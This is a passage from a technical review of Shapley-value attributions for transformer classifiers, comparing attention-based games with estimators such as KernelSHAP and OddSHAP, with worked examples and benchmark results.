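In the mutual game with the diagonal kept, a token's score is half the useful attention it gives and receives. A token can therefore rank high by collecting information from others. Suppose five content words are connected only to a full stop, whose position gathers their information and passes it to the classification token. If each pair weight is 0.1, the full stop scores 0.25 and each word scores 0.05. But masking the full stop may barely change the prediction if the mask token's position can gather the same information.

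The CLS game would not correct this. It would give all the credit to the full stop, just as it credited "film" for information that came from "great".

For a news item about falling retail sales, Eggen and colleagues list "as" first among the top tokens of the mutual game, ahead of "retail" and "sales". That token could be well connected but have little influence. A function word in the list doesn't prove this, though, because SHAP's list for the same item also includes one ("and").

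Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested such tokens directly in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every layer and head of several generative models. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16–24% more attention. Performance didn't clearly change in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models. The larger LLaMA model showed signs of harm, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B.

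In another of their experiments, inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens later, so function tokens still mattered. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute more through the content of their vectors than through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence has a gap because they verified the increase in attention at a distance of 5 tokens but reported no benefit at 40 to 90. They also changed raw attention, so the result applies most directly to games that don't use gradients.

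### Attention weights and interactions

A large attention weight between two tokens doesn't mean that they interact in the game-theoretic sense. The interaction between players i and j is what they gain or lose by acting together:

$$v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$$

Other players can change the interaction, so in a larger game we compute it for every coalition T that contains neither i nor j:

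$$I_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index averages these values. Each coalition T has the weight $|T|!\,(N-|T|-2)!/(N-1)!$, which gives every coalition size the same total weight.

In a repaired attention game, the interaction between two tokens equals their pair weight for every set T of other tokens present. Under the published lone-token rule, it depends on T. For tokens 1 and 2 in the earlier three-token example, it is .07 − .10 − .04 = −.07 when token 3 is absent and 1.07 − .70 − .30 + .16 = .23 when token 3 is present. The interaction index is the average of these two values, .08, which is close to the pair weight of .07. The negative value comes only from the lone-token rule and does not indicate that the tokens are redundant.

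In the model game, two words can exchange attention without interacting. On the route from "great" through the "film" position to the classification token, the first step has a positive pair weight. But if the "film" position passes on the same information when the word itself is masked, "great" contributes the same amount with or without "film", and the interaction is zero. Two words can also interact strongly when neither attends to the other. For example, "not" and "good" might each send information to the classification token, where a feed-forward layer combines them into a negative judgement.

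This distinction may explain why Eggen and colleagues found only weak correlations between raw attention and Shapley interactions. They report stronger correlations for the gradient alone, but these don't directly test the product of attention and gradient that M contains. They give no correlation coefficients.

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, studied interactions in the models themselves. They used the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, another way of averaging a pair's joint effect over contexts, and estimated it by sampling. They tested GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which predicts a masked one, on Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens. For each pair of tokens, they measured how far the effect of removing both differed from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

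Two tokens interacted less the farther they were from each other and from the predicted token, so Singhvi and colleagues compared pairs at equal distances. In GPT-2, words with a closer grammatical connection interacted more. The researchers call this relationship strong, but the rank correlations between grammatical distance and interaction were −0.05 to −0.09, and even −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. In BERT, the correlations had mixed signs. The result for idioms was clearer. In both models, words within a fixed expression interacted more than the average pair, and the effect was largest for idioms such as "close call", where the words lose their usual meanings.

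These results are also a reason not to treat attention patterns as interaction patterns. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that follow particular grammatical relations, but BERT's interactions don't consistently follow grammatical distance. The Shapley–Taylor study measures interactions by the length of a vector of differences, which is never negative, so it can't show whether the interactions are redundant or complementary.

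### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that they often don't. Their main findings were that attention correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that it was often possible to change the weights without substantially changing the output (as summarized by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025, in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*).

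A small example shows how the second finding can arise. Suppose "great" and "film" have identical value vectors in some layer, and the classification token attends to them with weights 0.5 and 0.3. Changing the weights to 0.1 and 0.7 reverses the ranking of the two words but leaves the output the same, because the total is still 0.8. Multiplying by the gradients doesn't prevent the reversal, since identical value vectors have identical gradients.

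Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also in 2019. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they proposed testing whether an alternative attention pattern is plausible under the model. They also objected to changing attention weights in isolation, because a network learns them together with its other parameters and the altered network may be one that training could not produce.

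Both sides could use the example with identical value vectors. Jain and Wallace would point out that the output doesn't require the weights 0.5 and 0.3. But in the trained network, the "great" position did supply 0.5 of the 0.8, which is part of how this model reached its output. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation should describe the computation that took place or identify what the output depends on. A user who wants to know what would happen if a word were missing needs the second kind.

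By 2026, the debate had largely turned to testing attention by intervention. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention is a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers should then test by changing the model, for example by switching off heads. They distinguish plausible explanations, which match human expectations, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model uses. They also warn that removing one component at a time can miss redundant ones, as with the two synonyms.

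Work by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests that much of the trouble comes from treating all heads alike. They learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples, removing random sets of tokens from each example 32 times to measure the true effects. Attention weighted by these coefficients predicted the effects of removing tokens about as well as methods that rerun the model many times for every new text. Averaging attention equally over the heads did poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. M also gives every head the same coefficient, although the gradients reduce the influence of heads that matter little to the prediction. Because the Shapley value is linear, learned coefficients would carry over directly to the CLS and mutual games.

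Tests against random tokens give attention some support. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the 20% of tokens with the highest attention with 50 random sets of the same size, in seven language models and four English tasks. For each set, they deleted all other tokens and measured how much of the prediction remained. The attention-based sets beat random ones more than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. But the result could depend on how tokens were removed. For Llama-3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based set beat random ones 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with words from other examples.

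Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation in three models between how well the selected tokens matched human annotations and how well they preserved the prediction. Sensible-looking words are therefore weak evidence that an attention game describes the model correctly.

The original problem, high attention on inputs that contribute little, also keeps appearing in applications. *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026) describes a model that predicts pedestrian flow from the buildings around a location. According to SHAP, the zone with the most attention didn't contribute meaningfully, and the cause is unclear.

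### One number per token

Even scores computed from the model itself lose information when they reduce a token's role to one number. People often read such scores as an additive model, in which removing a token lowers the output by that token's score. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, set out to prove that transformers can't represent functions of this form:

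$$F(t_1,\ldots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(t_i)$$

Here b is a constant and $w(t_i)$ is the fixed weight of token $t_i$.

The proof uses a text that repeats a single word. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, each extra copy should raise the output by 1.5. But all copies have the same value vector and attention weights sum to 1, so the attention output is an average of identical vectors and is the same for one copy as for ten. The next layer also receives identical vectors, so adding layers doesn't change this. The result also covers word weights that depend on position. It excludes trivial cases, such as a constant output or one that depends only on the first token.

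The proof assumes a model without positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real models could use these embeddings to distinguish texts of different lengths, but argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn the required calculation.

BERT's special tokens create a similar gap. Suppose the classification token gives equal attention to itself and each copy of "perfect". One, two or three copies then receive 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4 of its attention in total. Dividing this share by the remainder gives 1, 2 or 3, so a later feed-forward layer could in principle recover the count and produce an additive output. The strict impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to BERT as people normally use it.

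Experiments with unmodified models support the practical claim. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on short texts generated from ten words, where the log odds of a text's label were the sum of its words' weights. On texts that repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs barely changed with the number of copies, while simple fully connected networks approximately learned the sum. The true weight was 1.5 per copy, but SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were higher than that in short texts and lower in long ones, as we'd expect when a nearly constant total is divided among more copies.

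A Shapley value is still valid as a token's average contribution in whatever game the user defines, additive or not. But subtracting a token's score from the output doesn't generally predict the output without that token. Even within the mutual game, if the diagonal is omitted, removing a token lowers the total by twice its score.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, a simplified model with two numbers per token. A value v is the output the token would produce alone, and an importance s determines its weight among other tokens:

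$$F(t_1,\ldots,t_n)=\frac{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\,v(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}}$$

Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and a weight $e^s$ of 3, while "film" has a value of 0 and a weight of 1. SLALOM then outputs 2 for "great" alone and (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/4 = 1.5 for "great film". Two synonyms that each have a value of 2 also produce 2 together, so SLALOM can represent the redundancy that the attention game misses. But a weighted average never exceeds its largest value, so SLALOM can't represent two compliments that produce a higher output together than either does alone.

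The user must run the model on many shortened texts to obtain the two numbers. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from real reviews and found that a version of SLALOM fitted to such removals predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. This advantage disappeared on a benchmark that uses only the order of the tokens, where SLALOM's two numbers, combined into one score, had the same average result as SHAP on film reviews (0.032).

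## Estimating Shapley values from the model itself

The standard approach works with the model game. The user picks a rule for removing tokens, runs the model on a sample of coalitions and estimates the Shapley values from the outputs. The removal rule defines the game, and the number of runs largely determines how close the estimates are to that game's exact Shapley values.

### Ways to remove a token

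A text classifier has no setting for "this word is unknown", so the user has to decide what the model receives in place of a missing token. For "great film" without "great", the common choices are:

| Removal rule | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Mask token | A mask token, then "film" |
| Deletion | "film" alone, in first position |
| Baseline embedding | A zero or average vector, then "film" |
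| Baseline text | A neutral word such as "some", then "film" |
| Blocked attention | "film" in second position, with no attention to the first |

Each removal rule defines a different game, so the exact Shapley values can differ. *More Than Words* (2021) describes deletion for SHAP. Deleting a word moves later words forward and can reverse the meaning while leaving the text fluent, as when "not good" becomes "good". Replacing words with a mask token keeps the positions but produces unusual inputs. BERT's pretraining masks only about 12% of tokens and ordinary fine-tuning masks none, but a coalition of two words from a 15-word review contains 13 masks.

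Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use baseline text. They explain the score of a sentence about a company's "strong" "earnings" "for this quarter". FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, scores it at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their baseline sentence, which has no adjective and replaces the other two phrases with "financial statement" and "for this year", scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98. The opening words, "the company reported", are the same in both sentences, so they get zero whatever their effect on the model. If the baseline had "weak" in place of "strong", the Shapley value for "strong" would measure the contrast between those two words.

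*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) removes image patches by blocking attention to them in every layer. It sets their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. In the "great film" example, the classification token (CLS) attends to itself, "great" and "film" with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Blocking "film" before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.29 and 0.71. Setting the weight of "film" to zero after the softmax would leave them at 0.2 and 0.5, which sum to 0.7, and this would change the scale of the head's output.

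Covert and colleagues also tested different rules for removing patches by removing patches at random and measuring how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. Most rules worked well with less than 25% of the patches missing. Beyond that, predictions became unreliable unless they had first fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images. After fine-tuning, blocking attention and zeroing patches worked about equally well.

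Shapley values depend heavily on incomplete inputs, because the formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In only about a quarter of all orders are at least three quarters of the other tokens already visible when a given token joins. Fine-tuning makes the model's output more sensible on coalitions with fewer visible tokens, but the scores then explain the fine-tuned copy, which may differ from the original classifier.

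### Sampling orders of tokens

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Draw a random order of the tokens and start with all of them removed.
2. Restore the tokens one at a time in that order and run the model after each step.
3. Record how much the output rises or falls when each token returns.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each token's changes.

With the probabilities from the background section, restoring "great" first raises the output from 0.50 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.40. Restoring "film" then raises it to 0.95, a contribution of 0.05. In the other order, "film" contributes 0.10 and "great" contributes 0.35. The contributions in each order add up to 0.45, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after a single order, though the individual scores are still slightly wrong.

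The estimation error is the difference between such an estimate and the game's exact Shapley value. Its typical size is the standard deviation of the token's contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. For "great", the contributions of 0.40 and 0.35 have a standard deviation of 0.025, so 100 random orders give a typical error of 0.0025, and 400 orders halve it. Sampling more orders doesn't reduce an attention game's proxy error.

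### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores together by regression. It looks for the additive game that best matches the model's outputs. With the fully masked output subtracted, so that v of the empty set is 0, it chooses the scores that minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<N}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

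while requiring them to add up to $v(\mathcal{N})$. The weight of a coalition is

$$\pi(S)=\frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula gives infinite weight. *shapr* (2025), on a software package for R and Python, replaces infinity with a large constant such as one million. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) instead treats the two outputs as exact constraints.

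For "great film", the two single-word coalitions are worth 0.40 and 0.10, and each has weight 1/2. The scores must add up to 0.45, so if "great" gets x, "film" gets 0.45 − x. KernelSHAP minimizes

$$\tfrac12(0.40-x)^2+\tfrac12(0.10-0.45+x)^2$$

The minimum is at x = 0.375, which leaves 0.075 for "film". These are the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always gives the exact values when it includes every coalition.

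For longer texts, KernelSHAP samples coalitions, usually with probabilities proportional to π(S). For a 15-token text, about a third of the sampled coalitions contain either one token or 14. Very small and very large coalitions isolate the effect of a few tokens, while the values of medium-sized ones mix many effects.

According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), KernelSHAP's regression uses samples efficiently because every output helps estimate every token's score. In permutation sampling, each output affects only the scores of the token just restored and the token restored next. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate than permutation sampling on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features.

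Many implementations also evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. They show that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the values of coalitions and their complements. In the two-word example,

$$\phi_{\text{great}}=\tfrac12\bigl(v(\text{great})-v(\text{film})\bigr)+\tfrac12 v(\text{both})=0.15+0.225=0.375$$

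Adding the same amount to the values of "great" alone and "film" alone would change neither score. Paired sampling removes such shared amounts from the regression, where they would otherwise act as noise. It isn't guaranteed to help, because it also halves the number of independently drawn coalitions.

### Counting model runs

The table shows how many runs these methods take, including the two for the fully masked and complete texts. The last row gives the SHAP library's default number of sampled coalitions, which is twice the number of tokens plus 2,048.

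| Calculation | 15 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 32,768 | about 3 × 10^150 |
| One random order | 16 | 501 |
| 100 random orders | 1,402 | 49,902 |
| Fewest runs for a unique KernelSHAP fit | 16 | 501 |
| KernelSHAP library default | 2,078 | 3,048 |

The default gives about 139 runs per token for the short text but only six for the long one. Six runs per token are enough to fit the regression, but the fit can change a lot with the sample. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found that changing the random seed often left little overlap among the top-ranked features, especially in longer texts. The rankings became stable only with thousands of runs per text.

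Users can check for estimation error by repeating the estimate with another seed. If the two rankings disagree, the error is still too large. The same check is useful in studies that treat SHAP as the standard of comparison, as Eggen and colleagues do for longer texts, because noise in the SHAP ranking can make an attention game's ranking differ from it.

### Groups of tokens

For text, the SHAP library normally uses a different method called Partition SHAP. It merges neighbouring tokens into larger and larger groups until a binary tree covers the whole text. Starting from the top, it then divides the credit for each group between its two parts, down to single tokens.

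This produces Owen values, which average a token's contributions only over orders that keep the members of each group together. If three tokens are worth 1 together and 0 when any is missing, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree groups the first two tokens, four of the six orders remain. The third token comes last in two of them, so it receives 1/2, while the others receive 1/4 each. Running the model more times doesn't remove this difference, because the grouping is part of the definition of Owen values.

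The difference disappears in games where each interaction involves at most two tokens. Reversing an allowed order gives another allowed order, so the two tokens in a pair still split its weight equally. Grouping therefore wouldn't change the scores in either repaired attention game.

In a balanced tree, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of runs an exact calculation takes, from 172 for 16 tokens to 174,764 for 512. The library's default limit is 500 runs. The library splits the groups with the largest effects first, and tokens in a group that it never splits share that group's credit equally. Separating 500 tokens takes 499 splits of at least two runs each, so with the default limit many neighbouring tokens in a long text must receive identical scores.

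TransSHAP, which Kokalj and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts KernelSHAP to BERT classifiers without changing its estimator. KernelSHAP's code takes rows of numbers as input, so TransSHAP converts each altered row back into text before passing it to the model. It displays the scores in sentence order, which makes them easier to read. TransSHAP uses as many model runs as KernelSHAP and has the same estimation error.

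### Training a model to predict the scores

Covert and colleagues avoid repeating the sampling for every input by training a second vision transformer, the explainer, to output Shapley values. During training, they sample coalitions of patches from many images and run the classifier on each coalition. The explainer's loss is KernelSHAP's squared error, so training doesn't require exact Shapley values. They then add the same amount to every patch's score so that the scores sum to the total required by efficiency.

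In tests on images with 196 patches, one pass of the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds and is as accurate as KernelSHAP with roughly 120,000 runs, or 40,000 with paired sampling. KernelSHAP needed 300,000 to 1.2 million paired runs to converge, which took 30 minutes to two hours per image.

Training the explainer took 19 hours on a set of everyday photographs and 60 hours on a set of X-rays. The convergence times imply that 40,000 runs for one image take about four minutes, so 19 hours is enough time to do that for roughly 285 images. This comparison excludes the time for fine-tuning the classifier.

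The explainer has its own estimation error, and rerunning it on the same image doesn't reduce that error because it returns the same scores. Its scores had a correlation with converged KernelSHAP values of nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others. When the researchers deleted patches from the highest score down, the average probability of the class was 0.589 with the converged values and 0.691 with the explainer's scores (lower is better). Covert and colleagues proved that the average error approaches zero as the explainer's loss approaches its minimum, so better training can in principle reduce it.

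Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to text classifiers. They estimate the Shapley values of training texts with many runs, then train a model to predict those values. The model's output doesn't depend on a random seed, but any errors in the training estimates can carry over to its predictions.

### Making the transformer linear

*Efficient Shapley Values Calculation for Transformer Explainability* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only two forward passes and no gradients. The first pass records the attention weights, value vectors and feed-forward outputs of every layer. The second pass holds the recorded value vectors and feed-forward outputs fixed and keeps only the attention to one patch. Rearranging the matrices makes it possible to do this for all patches in a single pass.

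With those quantities fixed, the class logit is a sum of separate contributions from the patches, and these are the Shapley values of the resulting additive game. If we follow the fixed quantities through the layers and leave out normalization, the score of patch i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell}A^{\ell}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}\,(w_c\cdot u_i^{\ell})$$

Here $u_i^{\ell}$ is the patch's value vector in layer ℓ and $w_c$ contains the classification head's weights for class c. Each term has the same form as the product of attention and gradient, with the class weights $w_c$ in place of the gradient with respect to the head's output.

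Like the CLS row of M, the formula can credit "film" for information that came from "great". The recorded value vector of "film" already contains that information, and the vector stays fixed when the second pass removes "great". This proxy error comes from making the model linear, so more runs wouldn't change it.

The method still worked well on ImageNet images. Sun and colleagues masked patches from the highest score down and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Keeping a single patch and masking all others in the input gave an area of 31.85, while masking the attention instead gave 25.28. Fixing the value vectors as well made the largest difference, reducing the area to 16.67, and adding the fixed feed-forward outputs reduced it to 16.20. They didn't compare the patch scores with sampled Shapley values of the original model, so the size of the proxy error is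 unknown.

### Accuracy at a fixed number of runs

Newer estimators reduce the error by fitting a more flexible game than KernelSHAP's additive one. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, runs the model on paired coalitions, fits a set of decision trees to the outputs to find the most important interactions, and then includes those interactions in a regression. It needs only interactions among odd numbers of players, since the others cancel out of the Shapley values.

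The table gives mean squared errors in units of 0.00001, using about 100 runs per player. The text game uses DistilBERT on 14 tokens from a film review, and the image game uses a vision transformer on 16 large patches. Both games are small enough that exact Shapley values can be computed for comparison.

| Estimator | Text, 1,440 runs | Image, 1,705 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 |
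| LeverageSHAP (improved KernelSHAP) | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| PolySHAP with interactions of up to three players | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| RegressionMSR (decision trees with a correction) | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Taking square roots gives typical errors in the text game of about 0.025 for permutation sampling, 0.007 for OddSHAP and 0.006 for RegressionMSR. If the squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, permutation sampling would need about 19,400 runs to match OddSHAP, more than the 16,384 needed for exact calculation.

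OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight games, and its advantage was clearest with more players. With 101 features, its squared error was less than a quarter of RegressionMSR's. But the only text game had 14 tokens, so these results don't show how accurate OddSHAP would be on a 500-token review. A review that long would take 50,000 runs at 100 runs per token. With fewer than 5,000 runs, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the decision trees.

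One competing method in the same experiments assumes that interactions among five or more players are zero. It did very well on most of the decision-tree models, but its error on DistilBERT was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that larger interactions remain active in the neural networks, and an attention game built from pairs can't represent them.

### Correcting an approximate game

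Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of these estimators have the same main source of error. Their analysis covers probabilistic values, a family that includes the Shapley value and other weighted averages of a player's contributions. Each estimator relies, openly or implicitly, on a surrogate game h that approximates v and has Shapley values that are easy to compute. In its explicit form, the estimate after m runs is

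$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\gamma_i(S_t)\bigl(v(S_t)-h(S_t)\bigr)$$

The weight $\gamma_i(S)$ is the coefficient of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula divided by the probability of sampling $S$. The sum estimates the Shapley values of $v - h$. Since Shapley values are linear, adding those of $h$ gives an estimate of the Shapley values of $v$. The mean squared error is proportional to $1/m$ and is smaller when $h$ is close to $v$ on the coalitions that matter most.

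The EASE estimator uses 20% of its runs for a pilot sample. It fits a surrogate to the results, finds the coalition sizes where the surrogate is least accurate, and then samples those sizes more often. In tests with up to 200 runs per player, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range on six practical problems, including a vision transformer with 16 patches. Its advantage was small where a simple surrogate already captured most of the model's behaviour.

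An attention game could serve as the surrogate h, because its Shapley values have an exact formula and h doesn't have to be correct. For "great film", the mutual game without the diagonal gives each word a Shapley value of 0.18. Subtracting this game from the model game leaves values of 0.40 for "great" alone, 0.10 for "film" alone and 0.09 for the two together. The Shapley values of this difference are 0.195 for "great" and −0.105 for "film". Adding 0.18 to each gives 0.375 and 0.075, the exact Shapley values of the model game.

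This would turn the attention game's proxy error into estimation error, which more runs can reduce. Whether it would save runs depends on how well attention predicts the outputs for masked texts. In this example, attention predicts nothing for either word alone, so an additive surrogate would do better.

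## Comparing attention games with standard estimators

An attention game needs far less computation than the model game, but its Shapley values divide up a different quantity. Linearity gives an exact expression for the gap between the two. If v is the model game and h is the attention game, then for every token i

$$\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(h)=\phi_i(v-h)$$

The right-hand side is the proxy error. It is the Shapley value of a third game, in which each coalition's value is the difference between its values in the other two games.

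### Proxy error and estimation error

For most texts the exact values of the model game are out of reach, so users compare attention scores with a sampled estimate $\hat\phi_i$. The observed gap then has two parts:

$$\hat\phi_i-\phi_i(h)=\underbrace{\bigl(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i(v)\bigr)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\phi_i(v-h)}_{\text{proxy error}}$$

Running the model more often shrinks only the first part. Either part could cause SHAP and an attention game to rank tokens differently.

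If the two games differ by at most ε on every coalition, each token's proxy error is at most 2ε, because each marginal contribution is a difference between two coalition values. Small proxy errors don't imply that the games are close, because very different games can have the same Shapley values.

The units also differ, since one game divides a probability and the other an amount of attention. For a fair comparison, we can multiply the attention scores by a constant so that both sets of scores have the same total. For "great film", with the masked baseline subtracted, this gives:

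| Game | great | film | Proxy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model game | .375 | .075 | – |
| CLS game, rescaled | .402 | .048 | −.027 and .027 |
| Mutual game without the diagonal, rescaled | .225 | .225 | .150 and −.150 |

After rescaling, the proxy errors always add up to zero. In this invented example, the CLS game keeps the right order and the mutual game produces a tie.

Whether an attention game is accurate enough depends on how many model runs a standard estimator could use instead. In the OddSHAP experiments, permutation sampling had a typical error of about .025 on a 14-token review after 1,440 runs, which corresponds to about .05 after 360 runs. An attention game with a typical proxy error of .05 on that review would be as accurate as permutation sampling with 360 runs, and less accurate than permutation sampling with more. The two main benchmarks of attention-based Shapley values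 don't report this break-even point. They test the rankings indirectly, by masking tokens and measuring how the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Eggen and colleagues tested their games on public BERT models fine-tuned for SST-2, IMDb and AG News. Two of their metrics measure changes in the model's output $f_k$ for the explained class k. Let $r_b$ be the top b% of tokens according to some method. Then

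$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl(f_k(x)-f_k(x\setminus r_b)\bigr)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl(f_k(x)-f_k(r_b)\bigr)$$

where $x\setminus r_b$ is the text with those tokens masked, $r_b$ in the second formula is the text with all other tokens masked, and B contains the levels 0, 10, 20 and 50. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because masking its top tokens damages the prediction, and low sufficiency, because its top tokens alone nearly restore it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two as tests for necessary evidence and nearly sufficient evidence.

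Suppose the model gives a review a positive probability of .95, and masking has these effects:

| Level b | Top b% masked | Only top b% visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | .95 | .50 |
| 10% | .80 | .75 |
| 20% | .65 | .85 |
| 50% | .40 | .95 |

Comprehensiveness is (0 + .15 + .30 + .55)/5 = .20, and sufficiency is (.45 + .20 + .10 + 0)/5 = .15.

The formulas divide by five although there are only four levels, and the 0% level adds nothing to comprehensiveness because no words are masked. Multiplying comprehensiveness by 5/3 gives the average fall over the other three levels. For sufficiency, the 0% level masks every word, so its term is the same for every method and makes up .09 of the .15 in the example. Neither issue changes the order of methods within the study, but both make the numbers hard to compare with results from other papers.

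The third metric is an F1 score that compares the class the model predicts when only the top 20% of tokens are visible with the class it predicts for the full text. A perfect ranking would score 1.

### Results on short sentences

On SST-2 sentences of at most 15 tokens, Eggen and colleagues could include exact Shapley values of the model game:

| Source of the scores | F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
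|---|---|---|---|
| Model game, exact | .886 | .215 | .145 |
| SHAP | .886 | .216 | .138 |
| CLS game | .873 | .209 | .137 |
| Mutual game | .877 | .176 | .160 |
| Grad-SAM | .859 | .169 | .166 |
| CLS game, raw attention | .791 | .132 | .210 |
| Mutual game, raw attention | .688 | .102 | .256 |
| Random numbers | .627 | .074 | .267 |

The CLS game comes very close to SHAP with one forward and one backward pass. The 95% intervals for comprehensiveness are about ±.02, so the difference between .216 and .209 is within the margin of error. Even the intervals for SHAP and the mutual game overlap slightly. Since every method ranked the same sentences, intervals for the paired differences would have distinguished the methods better.

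SHAP and the CLS game also have slightly better sufficiency than the exact values that SHAP approximates. The differences are within the uncertainty, but a masking test can give a better score to an inexact ranking than to the exact one. Suppose either of two synonyms is enough to add .45 to the output, and a third word independently adds .20. The exact Shapley values are .225, .225 and .20. Masking the top-ranked token changes nothing because the other synonym remains, while masking the third word first would lower the output by .20. A high score in a masking test is therefore not evidence of a low proxy error.

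### Results on longer texts

The three larger test sets have no exact values, so SHAP is the only model-based method. Each cell gives F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Source of the scores | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .873 / .219 / .149 | .859 / .178 / .179 | .936 / .163 / .160 |
| CLS game | .845 / .227 / .153 | .812 / .236 / .208 | .928 / .144 / .170 |
| Mutual game | .823 / .166 / .178 | .810 / .125 / .213 | .911 / .102 / .187 |
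| Grad-SAM | .804 / .152 / .191 | .782 / .115 / .229 | .895 / .086 / .201 |
| Random numbers | .630 / .070 / .279 | .570 / .039 / .302 | .746 / .020 / .296 |

On IMDb, the CLS game beats SHAP on comprehensiveness, .236 to .178, but trails on F1 and sufficiency. The intervals are about ±.002, so chance in the choice of reviews doesn't explain this pattern. Masking the CLS game's top tokens lowers the output by an average of .39 across the three masking levels, compared with .30 for SHAP's top tokens.

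Redundancy could produce such a split. A long review tends to repeat its verdict, and the Shapley value of the model game divides the credit among the repetitions. If any one of five phrases is enough to add the full .45, each gets .09 and ranks below an unrelated phrase worth .10. Keeping one of the five is enough for good sufficiency, but good comprehensiveness requires masking all of them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that find compact, sufficient evidence from methods that find broad evidence.

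Eggen and colleagues rank tokens by absolute value, which may also have hurt SHAP. A word that counts strongly against the class ranks near the top, and masking it raises the output. For example, if three tokens add .30, −.20 and .15 to a baseline of .50, the output is .75. By absolute value, the top two are the first and second tokens, and masking them lowers the output by only .10. By signed score, the top two are the first and third, and masking them lowers it by .45. Scores in the CLS game are never negative, so taking absolute values doesn't change its ranking. Ranking tokens by signed SHAP scores would show how much of the CLS game's lead remains.

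Shapley averaging does not explain the lead, because the CLS game's scores are the CLS row of M. The mutual game does average over coalitions that interact, and it scores clearly worse on comprehensiveness in all four sets.

The mutual game still beats Grad-SAM everywhere, by .007 to .016 in comprehensiveness and .016 to .028 in F1. The improvement could come from adding the row sums, which Grad-SAM doesn't use, or from leaving out the special tokens' attention. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no row-sum baseline or word-only column-sum baseline.

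### A benchmark with attention flow

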